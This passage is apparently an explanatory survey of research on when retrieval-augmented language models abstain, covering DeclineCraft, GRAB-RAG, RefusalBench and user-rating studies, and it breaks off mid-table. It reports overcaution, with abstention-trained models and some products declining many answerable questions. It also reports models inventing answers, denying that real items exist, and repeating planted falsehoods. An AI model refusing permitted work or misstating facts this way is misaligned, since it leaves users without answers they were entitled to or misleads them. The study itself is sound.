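*DeclineCraft*, published in October 2026, tests 27 models with questions about the video game Minecraft. The game's developers keep adding items, and its players maintain a wiki with a dated history of every page. The researchers used that history to build a searchable collection of 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. A language model wrote 700 questions from those pages and 300 from pages created later.

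Each question opens with a short scenario. In one, a player riding a horse asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025, so the search returns passages on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, each with its own value. Gemma 4 31B correctly abstained, replying that the context covered only those four types and did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, answered 8.

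The prompt lets models draw on their training as well as the passages, so the researchers asked the 300 questions without retrieval to check whether any model had been trained on the new pages. Models without a published training cut-off did no better than GPT-OSS 120B, whose cut-off is June 2024, before any of those pages existed. GPT-OSS still scored 19.8%, apparently by applying old rules to new items. *DeclineCraft* counts such guesses as failures to abstain even when they are right, because the model has no way to confirm that the old rule still applies.

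A judge model labelled every response as an abstention, a premise denial or an answer. On a sample of 70 responses, its label matched the majority label from three human annotators 96% of the time. The researchers ran 13 of the models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies, so the averages below cover 40 configurations. Partly correct answers count half towards accuracy.

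| | No retrieval | One round of retrieval | Up to two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answered | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often with retrieved text than without it, but they counted abstentions across all questions, including those that the text answered. In *DeclineCraft*, retrieval made models decline more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones. If most questions are answerable, total abstentions can fall even as models decline more of the unanswerable ones, which may explain part of the apparent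 conflict.

### Why searching again can make things worse

In the version with further rounds, the model reads the first five passages and reports whether they are sufficient. If they are not, it writes up to five follow-up questions and receives more passages. It can do this twice before answering. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none.

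One of the unanswerable questions is about the twelve "archetypes" of a creature called the Sulfur Cube. GPT-OSS 120B invented three from memory. After one round of retrieval, it correctly abstained because the passages did not mention the creature. After further rounds, it found a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and replied that "Sulfur Cube" was another name for the Magma Cube and that it came in three sizes.

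More retrieved text is probably one reason models fail to abstain correctly. In a comparison of 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with further rounds of retrieval. The further rounds add text, but they also change the search queries and add a self-assessment, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributes.

Rashtchian and Juan suggested retrieving more text when the evidence is insufficient. Based on these results, a system that does so seems to need another check afterwards. But *DeclineCraft* may make the trade-off look worse than it usually is. The first search had returned the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so a second search had little left to find. Extra rounds could add many more correct answers where first searches often fail.

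Improving the search had a similar but weaker effect. Adding a reranker and a model that rewrites the query lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% across 12 models, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. All 12 models moved in the same direction, but very few of the individual differences were statistically significant.

The scenarios also make abstaining harder. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage the scenario had come from, which was on topic but did not help. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention for all ten models tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. Tests with short questions and no background may therefore overstate how often a system will abstain for people who explain their situation before asking.

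### Premise denial

Premise denial means claiming, without knowing, that something named in the question does not exist. One example is the answer that Green Fields raised no funds in December 2018.

*DeclineCraft* counts premise denials as failures because something missing from old documents may exist by the time someone asks about it. An assistant working from last year's staff handbook could tell an employee that this year's new leave scheme does not exist. The employee may have just read the announcement and know better, but a software agent may act on the same reply. A denial can also include another error, as when Qwen3 32B gave copper horse armor a value of 0.

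The models' premise denials are partly defensible, because copper horse armor did not exist on the date the collection ended and the prompt did not mention that the game might contain newer items. The researchers have not tested whether mentioning this would reduce the denials. A designer could easily try adding a line that gives the date of the documents.

How models compare depends on whether premise denials count as abstentions. With one round of retrieval, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting premise denials raises these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. The findings about retrieval mostly hold under this broader count. One round still significantly increases abstention in 32 configurations, and further rounds still significantly decrease it in 22.

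The effect of thinking depends much more on the rule for what counts as an abstention. Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average, and 55% of the lost abstentions became premise denials. When denials count as abstentions, correct abstention rose by only 1.9 points on average. With retrieval, thinking raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 for the other seven, so a designer can't count on thinking to improve abstention.

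### Model size and release date

Larger models answered more accurately. Across 20 models with published weights, total size had a rank correlation of 0.60 with accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.24 with correct abstention. Across all 27 models, release month had a rank correlation of −0.16 with correct abstention. Neither correlation with correct abstention is statistically significant.

With so few models, this is weak evidence that no link exists. A correlation across 27 models has to reach about 0.38 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate trend. The result for release date also depends on whether premise denials count as abstentions. If they do, newer models do better, with a correlation of 0.47. Newer models seem to answer fewer of these questions, often denying instead that the thing asked about exists.

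Abstention rates differ between models far more than size or age would predict. With one round of retrieval, Qwen3-Next 80B abstained on 13.0% of the unanswerable questions and Gemma 4 31B on 83.3%, while both attempted more than 95% of the answerable ones. Gemma may have had an advantage, because the researchers kept an unanswerable question only if Gemma judged that the retrieved passages did not answer it. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had no role in the screening, abstained on 73.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 97.4% of the answerable ones, so a model can have high rates on both measures without that advantage.

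### Models trained to abstain

*DeclineCraft* also includes two Trust-Align models, which were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and Abstain-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The table compares them with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from, using one round of retrieval.

| Model | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 49.1% |
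| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and the 7B version 42.7%. Every model without Trust-Align training attempted at least 78.7%. The questions that Trust-Align 3B declined were only somewhat harder than average for the original Qwen2.5 3B, whose accuracy was 43.2% on them and 49.1% overall. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 3B was about as accurate as the original, so the training made it answer less often without making its answers much better.

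At these rates, on a set of 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, Trust-Align 3B would correctly abstain about 11 more times than Qwen2.5 3B but give the equivalent of 21 fewer correct answers.

Song and colleagues trained Trust-Align to answer only from the documents and to decline otherwise, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. A model trained this way has to decline whenever the search misses the answer. But the search returned the source passage for 91% of answerable questions, so missed searches can explain only a small part of the 56% that Trust-Align 3B declined. The unfamiliar prompt and subject may explain some of the rest.

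Abstain-R1 looks better because it abstains correctly at nearly the same rate and loses much less accuracy. But much of its gain comes from its prompt. When the researchers gave the original Qwen2.5 3B the same prompt, it abstained correctly on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones, compared with 87.7% and 73.1% for Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1's developers trained it without retrieved passages, so it too was tested under conditions unlike those of its training.

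Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, an ordinary model, had the same correct abstention rate as Abstain-R1, 87.7%, and attempted more of the answerable questions, 78.7%. The researchers conclude that training moved these three models along the existing trade-off between answering and abstaining but did not improve on it.

### When a passage supports the wrong answer

Retrieved passages can also contain a false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) compares this situation with missing evidence. It introduces a benchmark called GRAB-RAG that poses the same question with different sets of five passages. For the missing-evidence version, Setiawan removed the correct passages and used highly ranked passages without the answer. For the misleading version, Setiawan changed the answer in a correct passage and placed that passage among four without the answer.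 When the question is who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the original passage names Tami Lynn and the altered one names Anne Archer.

The three models, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The 1,000 questions come from Natural Questions, which has mostly simple factual questions, and from HotpotQA, where answers usually combine several facts. A clean alteration was possible for 532 of them.

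One prompt told the models to answer only from the context and to abstain if it did not contain enough information. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 3% of the questions. When the context included a misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and 3% were correct.

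Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, but the models were arguably following their instructions. A passage that falsely names Anne Archer is still sufficient context by Joren and colleagues' definition. Setiawan similarly concludes that an instruction to abstain makes the model check whether the evidence is sufficient, but not whether it is correct. Asking the model to reason about sufficiency first lowered the rate only slightly, to 37.8%.

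Some of the remaining abstentions may have been easy, since 26 of a sample of 200 altered passages no longer made sense. In one, Indonesia's opponent in a conflict was a brewery. Leaving out those 26 passages made little difference to the results.

### What a conflict check costs

Setiawan also tested a check that compares the passages with what the model remembers:

1. The model answers from the passages. If it abstains, the system abstains.
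2. The same model answers again without any passages and states its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. If it declines this time, or its confidence is below 50, the system gives the answer from the passages.
4. Otherwise the system compares the two answers. It gives the answer from the passages if they agree closely enough, and abstains if they don't.

The comparison uses the F1 score, a measure of how many words two answers share:

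F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the first answer that also appear in the second, and R is the share of words in the second that appear in the first. The system counts the answers as agreeing only if F1, the harmonic mean of P and R, is at least 0.8. If the passages give "Don Shula" and the model remembers "Shula", P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The system treats this as a conflict, although both answers name the same football coach.

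The check cut answers to misleading passages from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also blocked many correct answers. In the table, "correct answers lost" is the share of questions on which the system abstained even though the model had answered them correctly from good passages when told it could abstain, so it is zero by definition in the second row.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages | Correct answers lost |
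|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain if evidence is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The conflict check loses half of the correct answers because it relies on the models' poor recall. Without passages, the models answered only 12.0% of the 532 questions correctly. When they gave an answer, their stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100, so the cutoff of 50 removed almost none of the wrong answers. The system therefore often abstained because a correct passage conflicted with a wrong answer that the model had recalled with high confidence.

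The contradiction check replaces the word comparison with a separate model that tests whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. It lost fewer correct answers than the word comparison did. But neither check finds a conflict if the model's memory contains the same falsehood as the passage.

Another experiment shows how much the results depend on the model's memory. For Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan replaced the remembered answer with the known correct one. The share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the rate of answers to misleading passages stayed at about 7%. A live system has no answer key, but a larger model's memory or a second independent source might replace it. Setiawan did not test either substitute, and presents both checks as diagnostic tools rather than methods to deploy.

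### Why the benchmarks disagree about missing evidence

When the evidence is missing, models in GRAB-RAG abstain at least 97% of the time and models in *DeclineCraft* only 56%. The choice of models does not explain this gap, because Qwen2.5 7B appears in both tests. It abstained on 57.0% of *DeclineCraft*'s unanswerable questions, while a compressed version of it abstained on all 532 GRAB-RAG questions when the evidence was missing. The two tests differ in several other ways.

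| | *DeclineCraft* | GRAB-RAG, missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted knowledge | Passages and the model's own knowledge | Passages only |
| Questions | New game items, each after a short scenario | General facts, with the answer removed from the passages |
| Form of the response | Free text | A form with a field for "answer" or "abstain" |
| Premise denial | Counts as a failure | Has no category of its own |

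Whether the prompt lets the model use its own knowledge probably matters most. *DeclineCraft* repeated part of its test with a prompt from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tells the model to answer only from the supplied text. Six open models, some tested both with and without thinking, then declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, which is close to the GRAB-RAG result. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5–19% under the prompt that let them use their own knowledge.

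The models lost correct answers partly because of the set-up. They received only one passage per question, and it was the right one for 46% of the answerable questions. A model that followed the instruction had to decline many of the others. With a better search, the models would lose fewer correct answers.

Deciding whether to abstain is harder for a model that may use what it learned in training as well as the retrieved passages, because a plausible guess about copper armor, for example, can be hard to distinguish from a fact it learned. A model that may use only the passages just has to check whether they contain the answer.

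The questions also matter, because GRAB-RAG's are about people, places and events that exist, so the model has little reason to deny a premise. In *DeclineCraft*, counting premise denials as abstentions raises the average from 56.4% to 70.2%, which would close about a third of the gap with GRAB-RAG. The scenarios also lower the *DeclineCraft* figure, by about six points in the models that were also tested without them. GRAB-RAG's form may help too, since it always presents abstaining as one of two ordinary choices.

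A designer can therefore make a model abstain very often when evidence is missing by restricting it to the retrieved passages. This loses few correct answers about a company's private contracts, because the model is unlikely to know their contents anyway. With public facts, whenever the search fails, the model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly from memory. The restriction doesn't protect against a false passage in either case.

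### Declining questions that have an answer

*RefusalBench* takes questions that leading models had answered correctly and adds a flaw to the question or the text supplied with it. The flaw may be an ambiguity, a contradiction, a missing fact, a false premise, a request for more detail than the text gives, or a request for an opinion, and each type comes in three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer despite the mildest flaws, which tests for excessive caution. For stronger flaws, it should decline and select the right reason from a list.

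On the single-document version, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. The answerable questions came with slightly flawed text, so it would probably decline fewer of them with clean passages. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other.

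On single documents, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for it. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. These figures are not comparable with those in *DeclineCraft*, because here a refusal with the wrong reason counts as a failure. Models often chose "missing information" when the problem was something else. A user might not mind, since the system still withheld a bad answer, but the wrong reason would mislead them about what to fix.

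Muhamed and colleagues also found that missing information was the easiest problem for models to identify, while requests for more detail than the text gave were nearly impossible for them to identify. If a text gives two people's salaries and the user asks for the city's average income, the text contains figures, but they don't answer the question. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

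Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) built *LIT-RAGBench* around invented companies and products so that models could not answer from memory. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese and made 60 that call for abstention, nearly all by removing the relevant passages. They then translated the set into English. The table shows three of the 15 models they tested.

| Model | Correct abstentions, Japanese (of 60) | Correct abstentions, English (of 60) | Answerable questions declined, Japanese (of 54) | Answerable questions declined, English (of 54) |
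|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57 | 58 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 54 | 56 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 50 | 11 | 12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best abstention score in both languages, but its lead over GPT-5 was small. In English, it made two more correct abstentions than GPT-5 but also declined 15 more answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B made fewer correct abstentions than GPT-5 and declined more answerable questions, so models differ in more than caution. A weak model can fail to recognize whether the passages contain an answer. Itai and colleagues found, for example, that models often abstained when a large table had been split across several passages, even though the passages together held the answer.

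The set is small, so a difference of two or three questions could be chance. The large difference between Claude's results in the two languages is more concerning, since the questions are the same. A team that tunes abstention in one language should retest it in any other language its users write in.

UAEval4RAG, a 2025 benchmark by Peng and colleagues, generates six types of unanswerable request and scores them together with answerable ones. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's main lesson is that changing a RAG system's components shifts the balance between performance on the two kinds of request. The pipeline experiments in *DeclineCraft* suggest the same, so a new reranker or a larger number of passages is a reason to measure abstention again, even if the answering model stays the same.

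The newest models in *DeclineCraft* date from April 2026, and those in GRAB-RAG, *RefusalBench* and *LIT-RAGBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Since *DeclineCraft* found no clear improvement with release date, its results give little basis for predicting how newer models would do.

### Declining and then answering anyway

Some responses contain a statement that the evidence is missing, followed by an answer. Researchers call this partial abstention. A judge that must choose between "declined" and "answered" can reasonably label such a response either way.

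Khoeurn and colleagues counted hedges separately from clean refusals. They asked 100 questions, 10 of them unanswerable, about 245 Korean policy reports, and compared a basic RAG system with one in which five language-model agents plan, search, select, write and check. A keyword rule classified a response as a clean refusal if it contained the phrase "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters, and as a hedge if it contained the phrase but was longer, or if it admitted a gap in other words.

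The multi-agent system often hedged on unanswerable questions. The basic system refused them without hedging, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable questions. Its prompt told it to answer only from the retrieved text and gave it a fixed sentence for declining, so this result resembles that of the *DeclineCraft* test with a similar instruction. Ten unanswerable questions are too few for a precise rate, even with repeated runs.

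Whether a hedge is an error depends on how the reader uses it. Suppose a researcher asks for a region's 2020 figure, and the system says it can't find one but gives the 2019 figure. A careful reader may find that more useful than a refusal, but a hurried one may copy the number without noticing the year. *DeclineCraft* applies a strict rule, labeling any response that declines and then answers as an answer. GRAB-RAG avoids the problem by making the model choose between answering and abstaining.

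Automatic scoring handles these cases badly. A judge model agreed with human reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases when Khoeurn and colleagues asked it whether a system had correctly declined. Their keyword rule agreed with reviewers on clean refusals in 67 of 80 cases, but nobody checked how it distinguished hedges from answers. In *DeclineCraft*, judges and annotators disagreed most often about responses that began with the requested abstention sentence and then denied that the item existed. A team that measures abstention by searching its logs for a phrase such as "the context does not contain the answer" will therefore count some answers and premise denials as abstentions.

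## What an abstention costs and how to price it

Training a model to abstain, as Trust-Align does, prevents some wrong answers but also loses some right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The decision rule

Give a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0 points and a wrong answer −c. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

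p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if

p > c / (1 + c)

At c = 1 the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and at c = 3 when it is more than 75% likely. At c = 0 a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention, so the system should always guess.

The points can stand for time, money or harm. Suppose a right answer saves an employee 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30, so c = 3. If an abstention wastes 2 minutes, because the employee rewords the question and tries again, a right answer is 12 minutes better than an abstention and a wrong one is 28 minutes worse. This lowers c to 28/12, or about 2.3, and lowers the minimum confidence from 75% to 70%.

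The table applies the rule to the toy set of 100 questions, using the earlier counts of right and wrong answers at each cutoff.

| c | Minimum chance of being right | No gate | Cutoff 0.60 | Cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 63 | 44 |
| 1 | 50% | 36 | 44 | 37 |
| 3 | 75% | −28 | 6 | 23 |
| 9 | 90% | −220 | −108 | −19 |

With no penalty, the system does best without a gate. The 0.60 cutoff is best at c = 1 and the 0.75 cutoff at c = 3. At c = 9 every option scores below zero, so the designer should switch the system off or find a better way to separate right answers from wrong ones.

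The designer doesn't need an exact value of c. The system would get 28% of the questions scoring below 0.60 right, so declining them is better than answering if c is above about 0.4. It would get 61% of those between 0.60 and 0.75 right, so declining them too is better if c is above about 1.6. It gets 86% of those above 0.75 right, so answering them is better until c reaches about 6.3. A designer who is sure that a wrong answer does two to five times as much harm as a right one does good can therefore choose the 0.75 cutoff.

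### Calibrated confidence

To apply the rule to individual answers, a system needs a calibrated estimate of p for each one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Similarly, when a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

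Overconfidence makes the rule let through answers it should block. If a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time, then at c = 3 the system will give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. Setiawan's small models were far more overconfident than this when answering from memory.

GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, according to OpenAI measurements that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is a reason to test a chat model's stated confidence before relying on it.

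Besides being calibrated, the confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that reported 68% confidence for every question in the toy set would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 68 of the 100 right. But at c = 3 it would decline all of them and score 0, while the 0.75 cutoff scores 23.

A designer can correct poor calibration by grouping the answers to held-out questions by stated confidence and measuring the share that are right in each group. The system then uses that share as p. The same method turns retrieval scores into probabilities, as with the 28%, 61% and 86% above. But the designer has to repeat the measurement if the documents, the model or the users' questions change.

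### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out someone's birthday from general patterns, so it must have learned the date to answer reliably. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers for roughly 20% of birthdays or more.

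Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but scoring by accuracy discourages this. An abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of matching a birthday. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Accuracy scoring is the case c = 0 in the decision rule.

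"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper by four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

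Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an abstention whenever the search fails. The argument shows what accuracy scores reward, not how strongly they shaped any particular model. Abstention rates in *DeclineCraft* varied widely between models whose developers face the same public benchmarks, so developers' own choices must matter a great deal too.

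### Telling the model the penalty

The 2026 paper proposes "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question. For example, a prompt can specify that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0. The model can then guess on an exam and abstain when errors carry a heavy penalty.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, then judges whether the answers are consistent, and the system abstains if they aren't. The table shows the check's effect when the prompt did not mention scoring. The percentages of wrong answers and the break-even penalties follow from the reported scores at penalties of 0 and 1.

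| Model | Right without check | Right with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check | Check pays if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. But the check is worthwhile for all of them once the penalty for a wrong answer is a little more than half the credit for a right one.

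When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, the check was a different version in which the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too many questions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

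Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold with their questions. The designer of a RAG system could put one in the standing instructions, though this experiment did not test RAG systems. The designer would still have to choose the number, and some wrong answers do more harm than others. An invented capacity limit for an elevator, for example, usually does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. OpenAI's published guidance only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, so it is compatible with any c above zero.

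### Penalty scores for three RAG products

Do Rosario and colleagues, who all work for CustomGPT.ai, penalized wrong answers when scoring the company's product and two others. Their main score uses a penalty of 4, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. They also recalculated the score with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. They did not tell the products about the scoring.

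On accuracy alone, Gemini came first with 96.8%, followed by OpenAI with 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai with 86.6%. At a penalty of 4, OpenAI came first. Its lead over Gemini fell just short of the study's threshold for statistical significance, and the difference between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily have been due to chance.

The scoring departs from the decision rule only for the 18 questions whose answers were missing from the collection, where the researchers deducted the full penalty for any answer, even a correct one. The table gives their scores, followed in brackets by scores recalculated to count those correct answers as right.

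| Product | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 (0.929) | 0.862 (0.872) | 0.757 (0.777) |
| Gemini | 0.916 (0.938) | 0.793 (0.848) | 0.588 (0.698) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 (0.844) | 0.767 (0.777) | 0.645 (0.665) |

Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI leads at every penalty and that CustomGPT.ai, their own product, overtakes Gemini at the highest. In the recalculated scores, shown in brackets, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at 9. CustomGPT.ai therefore beats Gemini only if correct answers that the documents don't support count as errors. The bracketed scores are more suitable for a buyer who mainly cares about correctness.

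The test also shows that abstaining can lose right answers when most questions are answerable. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 11.1% of the questions, although the collection lacked the answer to only 1.8%. In 89% of its abstentions on answerable questions, its search had returned no sources. It could probably have answered many of those questions correctly, since Gemini answered nearly everything and was right 97% of the time. CustomGPT.ai's product declined the most of the three, although only the other two had been instructed to decline.

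### How people rate abstentions

Penalty scores count an abstention as neutral, but the people who asked the question may not. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. They prepared the responses in advance and animated them to look as if they were being typed live.

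The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two abstentions each, and two groups saw four each. In each pair, one group was told only that the AI was unable to answer, while the other was also given a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining responses were correct answers and half were deliberate falsehoods, which the study calls hallucinations.

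Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. All four groups that saw abstentions were most satisfied with correct answers, less with hallucinations, and least with abstentions. They also rated the hallucinations about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct answers, so failing to notice any difference can't explain why they preferred false answers to none.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when they made up 11% of responses. When they made up 22%, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The 0.60 cutoff in the toy set declines 18% of questions, which is between those two rates, so it is unclear from these results whether giving reasons would help there.

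Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was slightly lower with two abstentions than with none (3.21 against 3.38), even though the abstentions included reasons. The low ratings of the two abstentions account for the whole difference, since the other responses got similar ratings in both groups.

People's overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the others. They also saw less difference in accuracy between correct and false answers, so the people who most disliked abstention may also be the most vulnerable to wrong answers.

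Participants did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes abstained. They had no reason to, because half of the answers in every group were false. A gate that works would make the remaining answers more accurate, and users might come to value that.

Nahar and colleagues measured how participants reacted to prepared answers, not the harm of acting on them. Participants did not choose the questions or have to make decisions based on the answers. Someone might be satisfied with a false answer about a refund deadline, then lose the refund by relying on it. The abstentions also included no related passage or suggestion of where to look next, though a RAG system could provide either.

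### When ratings train or select models

Satisfaction ratings imply a value of c. The gaps that Nahar and colleagues report correspond to average ratings of about 3.8 for correct answers, 3.0 for hallucinations and 1.4 for abstentions. If an abstention scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, a hallucination scores about 0.7, rather than the 0 it would get under an accuracy metric, so c is about −0.7.

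This matters because developers train models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the preferred kinds of response more likely. Nahar and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. If raters prefer the false answer "State College" to an admission of uncertainty, the model may learn to guess.

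The researchers did not train a model on their ratings, so this is a prediction. Developers can also tell raters to check facts and penalise errors, which would change the ratings.

The operator of a RAG system can make the same mistake without any training, by choosing the version that users approve of most. At c = −0.7, the toy system scores 90 points with no gate, 76 with the 0.60 cutoff and 49 with the 0.75 cutoff. The operator would therefore choose the version with no gate, which gives 32 wrong answers, over the one with the 0.75 cutoff, which gives 7.

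Nahar and colleagues recommend separately measuring the correctness of answers, the appropriateness of abstentions and users' opinions. An operator can check a sample of responses against the documents and score them, with a penalty for errors based on their consequences. Asking users about the whole system may also give a fairer measure of abstentions than asking about each response, since most participants' overall opinions did not suffer when the system abstained.

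## Whether disclaimers change what people do with wrong answers

A disclaimer helps only if it makes people reject wrong answers more often without making them reject as many right ones. A good test therefore includes both right and wrong answers, and records what people do, because someone can trust a system less and still follow its answers.

### Telling better judgement from general distrust

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both reliance on wrong advice and failure to use good advice. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each person also estimated from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). People first answered alone, then read advice that GPT-4o had written in advance and answered again.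 Good answers earned a small bonus. About half of the LSAT advice was deliberately wrong.

A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice, always followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information because the assistant might lack "complete information about your context". Two more groups saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out.

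If the advice matches someone's first answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on it. Bo and colleagues therefore used only the cases where the two differed, and calculated what they call the appropriate reliance ratio:

R = a / b

Here a is the share of cases in which people adopted advice that was better than their own answer, and b is the share in which they adopted advice that was no better. Swapping one wrong LSAT answer for another counts towards b. A high b indicates overreliance, and a low a indicates under-reliance. When R is 1, people adopt both kinds of advice equally often.

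A higher ratio isn't always an improvement, so it has to be read together with the two shares behind it. If the share of correct answers that people follow (a) fell from 60% to 30%, and the share of wrong answers that they follow (b) fell from 40% to 15%, the ratio R would rise from 1.5 to 2, but people would be ignoring most of the correct answers.

With the jars, people could also move only part of the way towards the advice. Bo and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

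w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400, reads advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a w of 0.5. The researchers calculated R three times, counting a person as relying on the advice if w was above 0.01, 0.5 or 0.99.

| Task | Good advice adopted: control | Good advice adopted: disclaimer | Bad advice adopted: control | Bad advice adopted: disclaimer | R: control | R: disclaimer |
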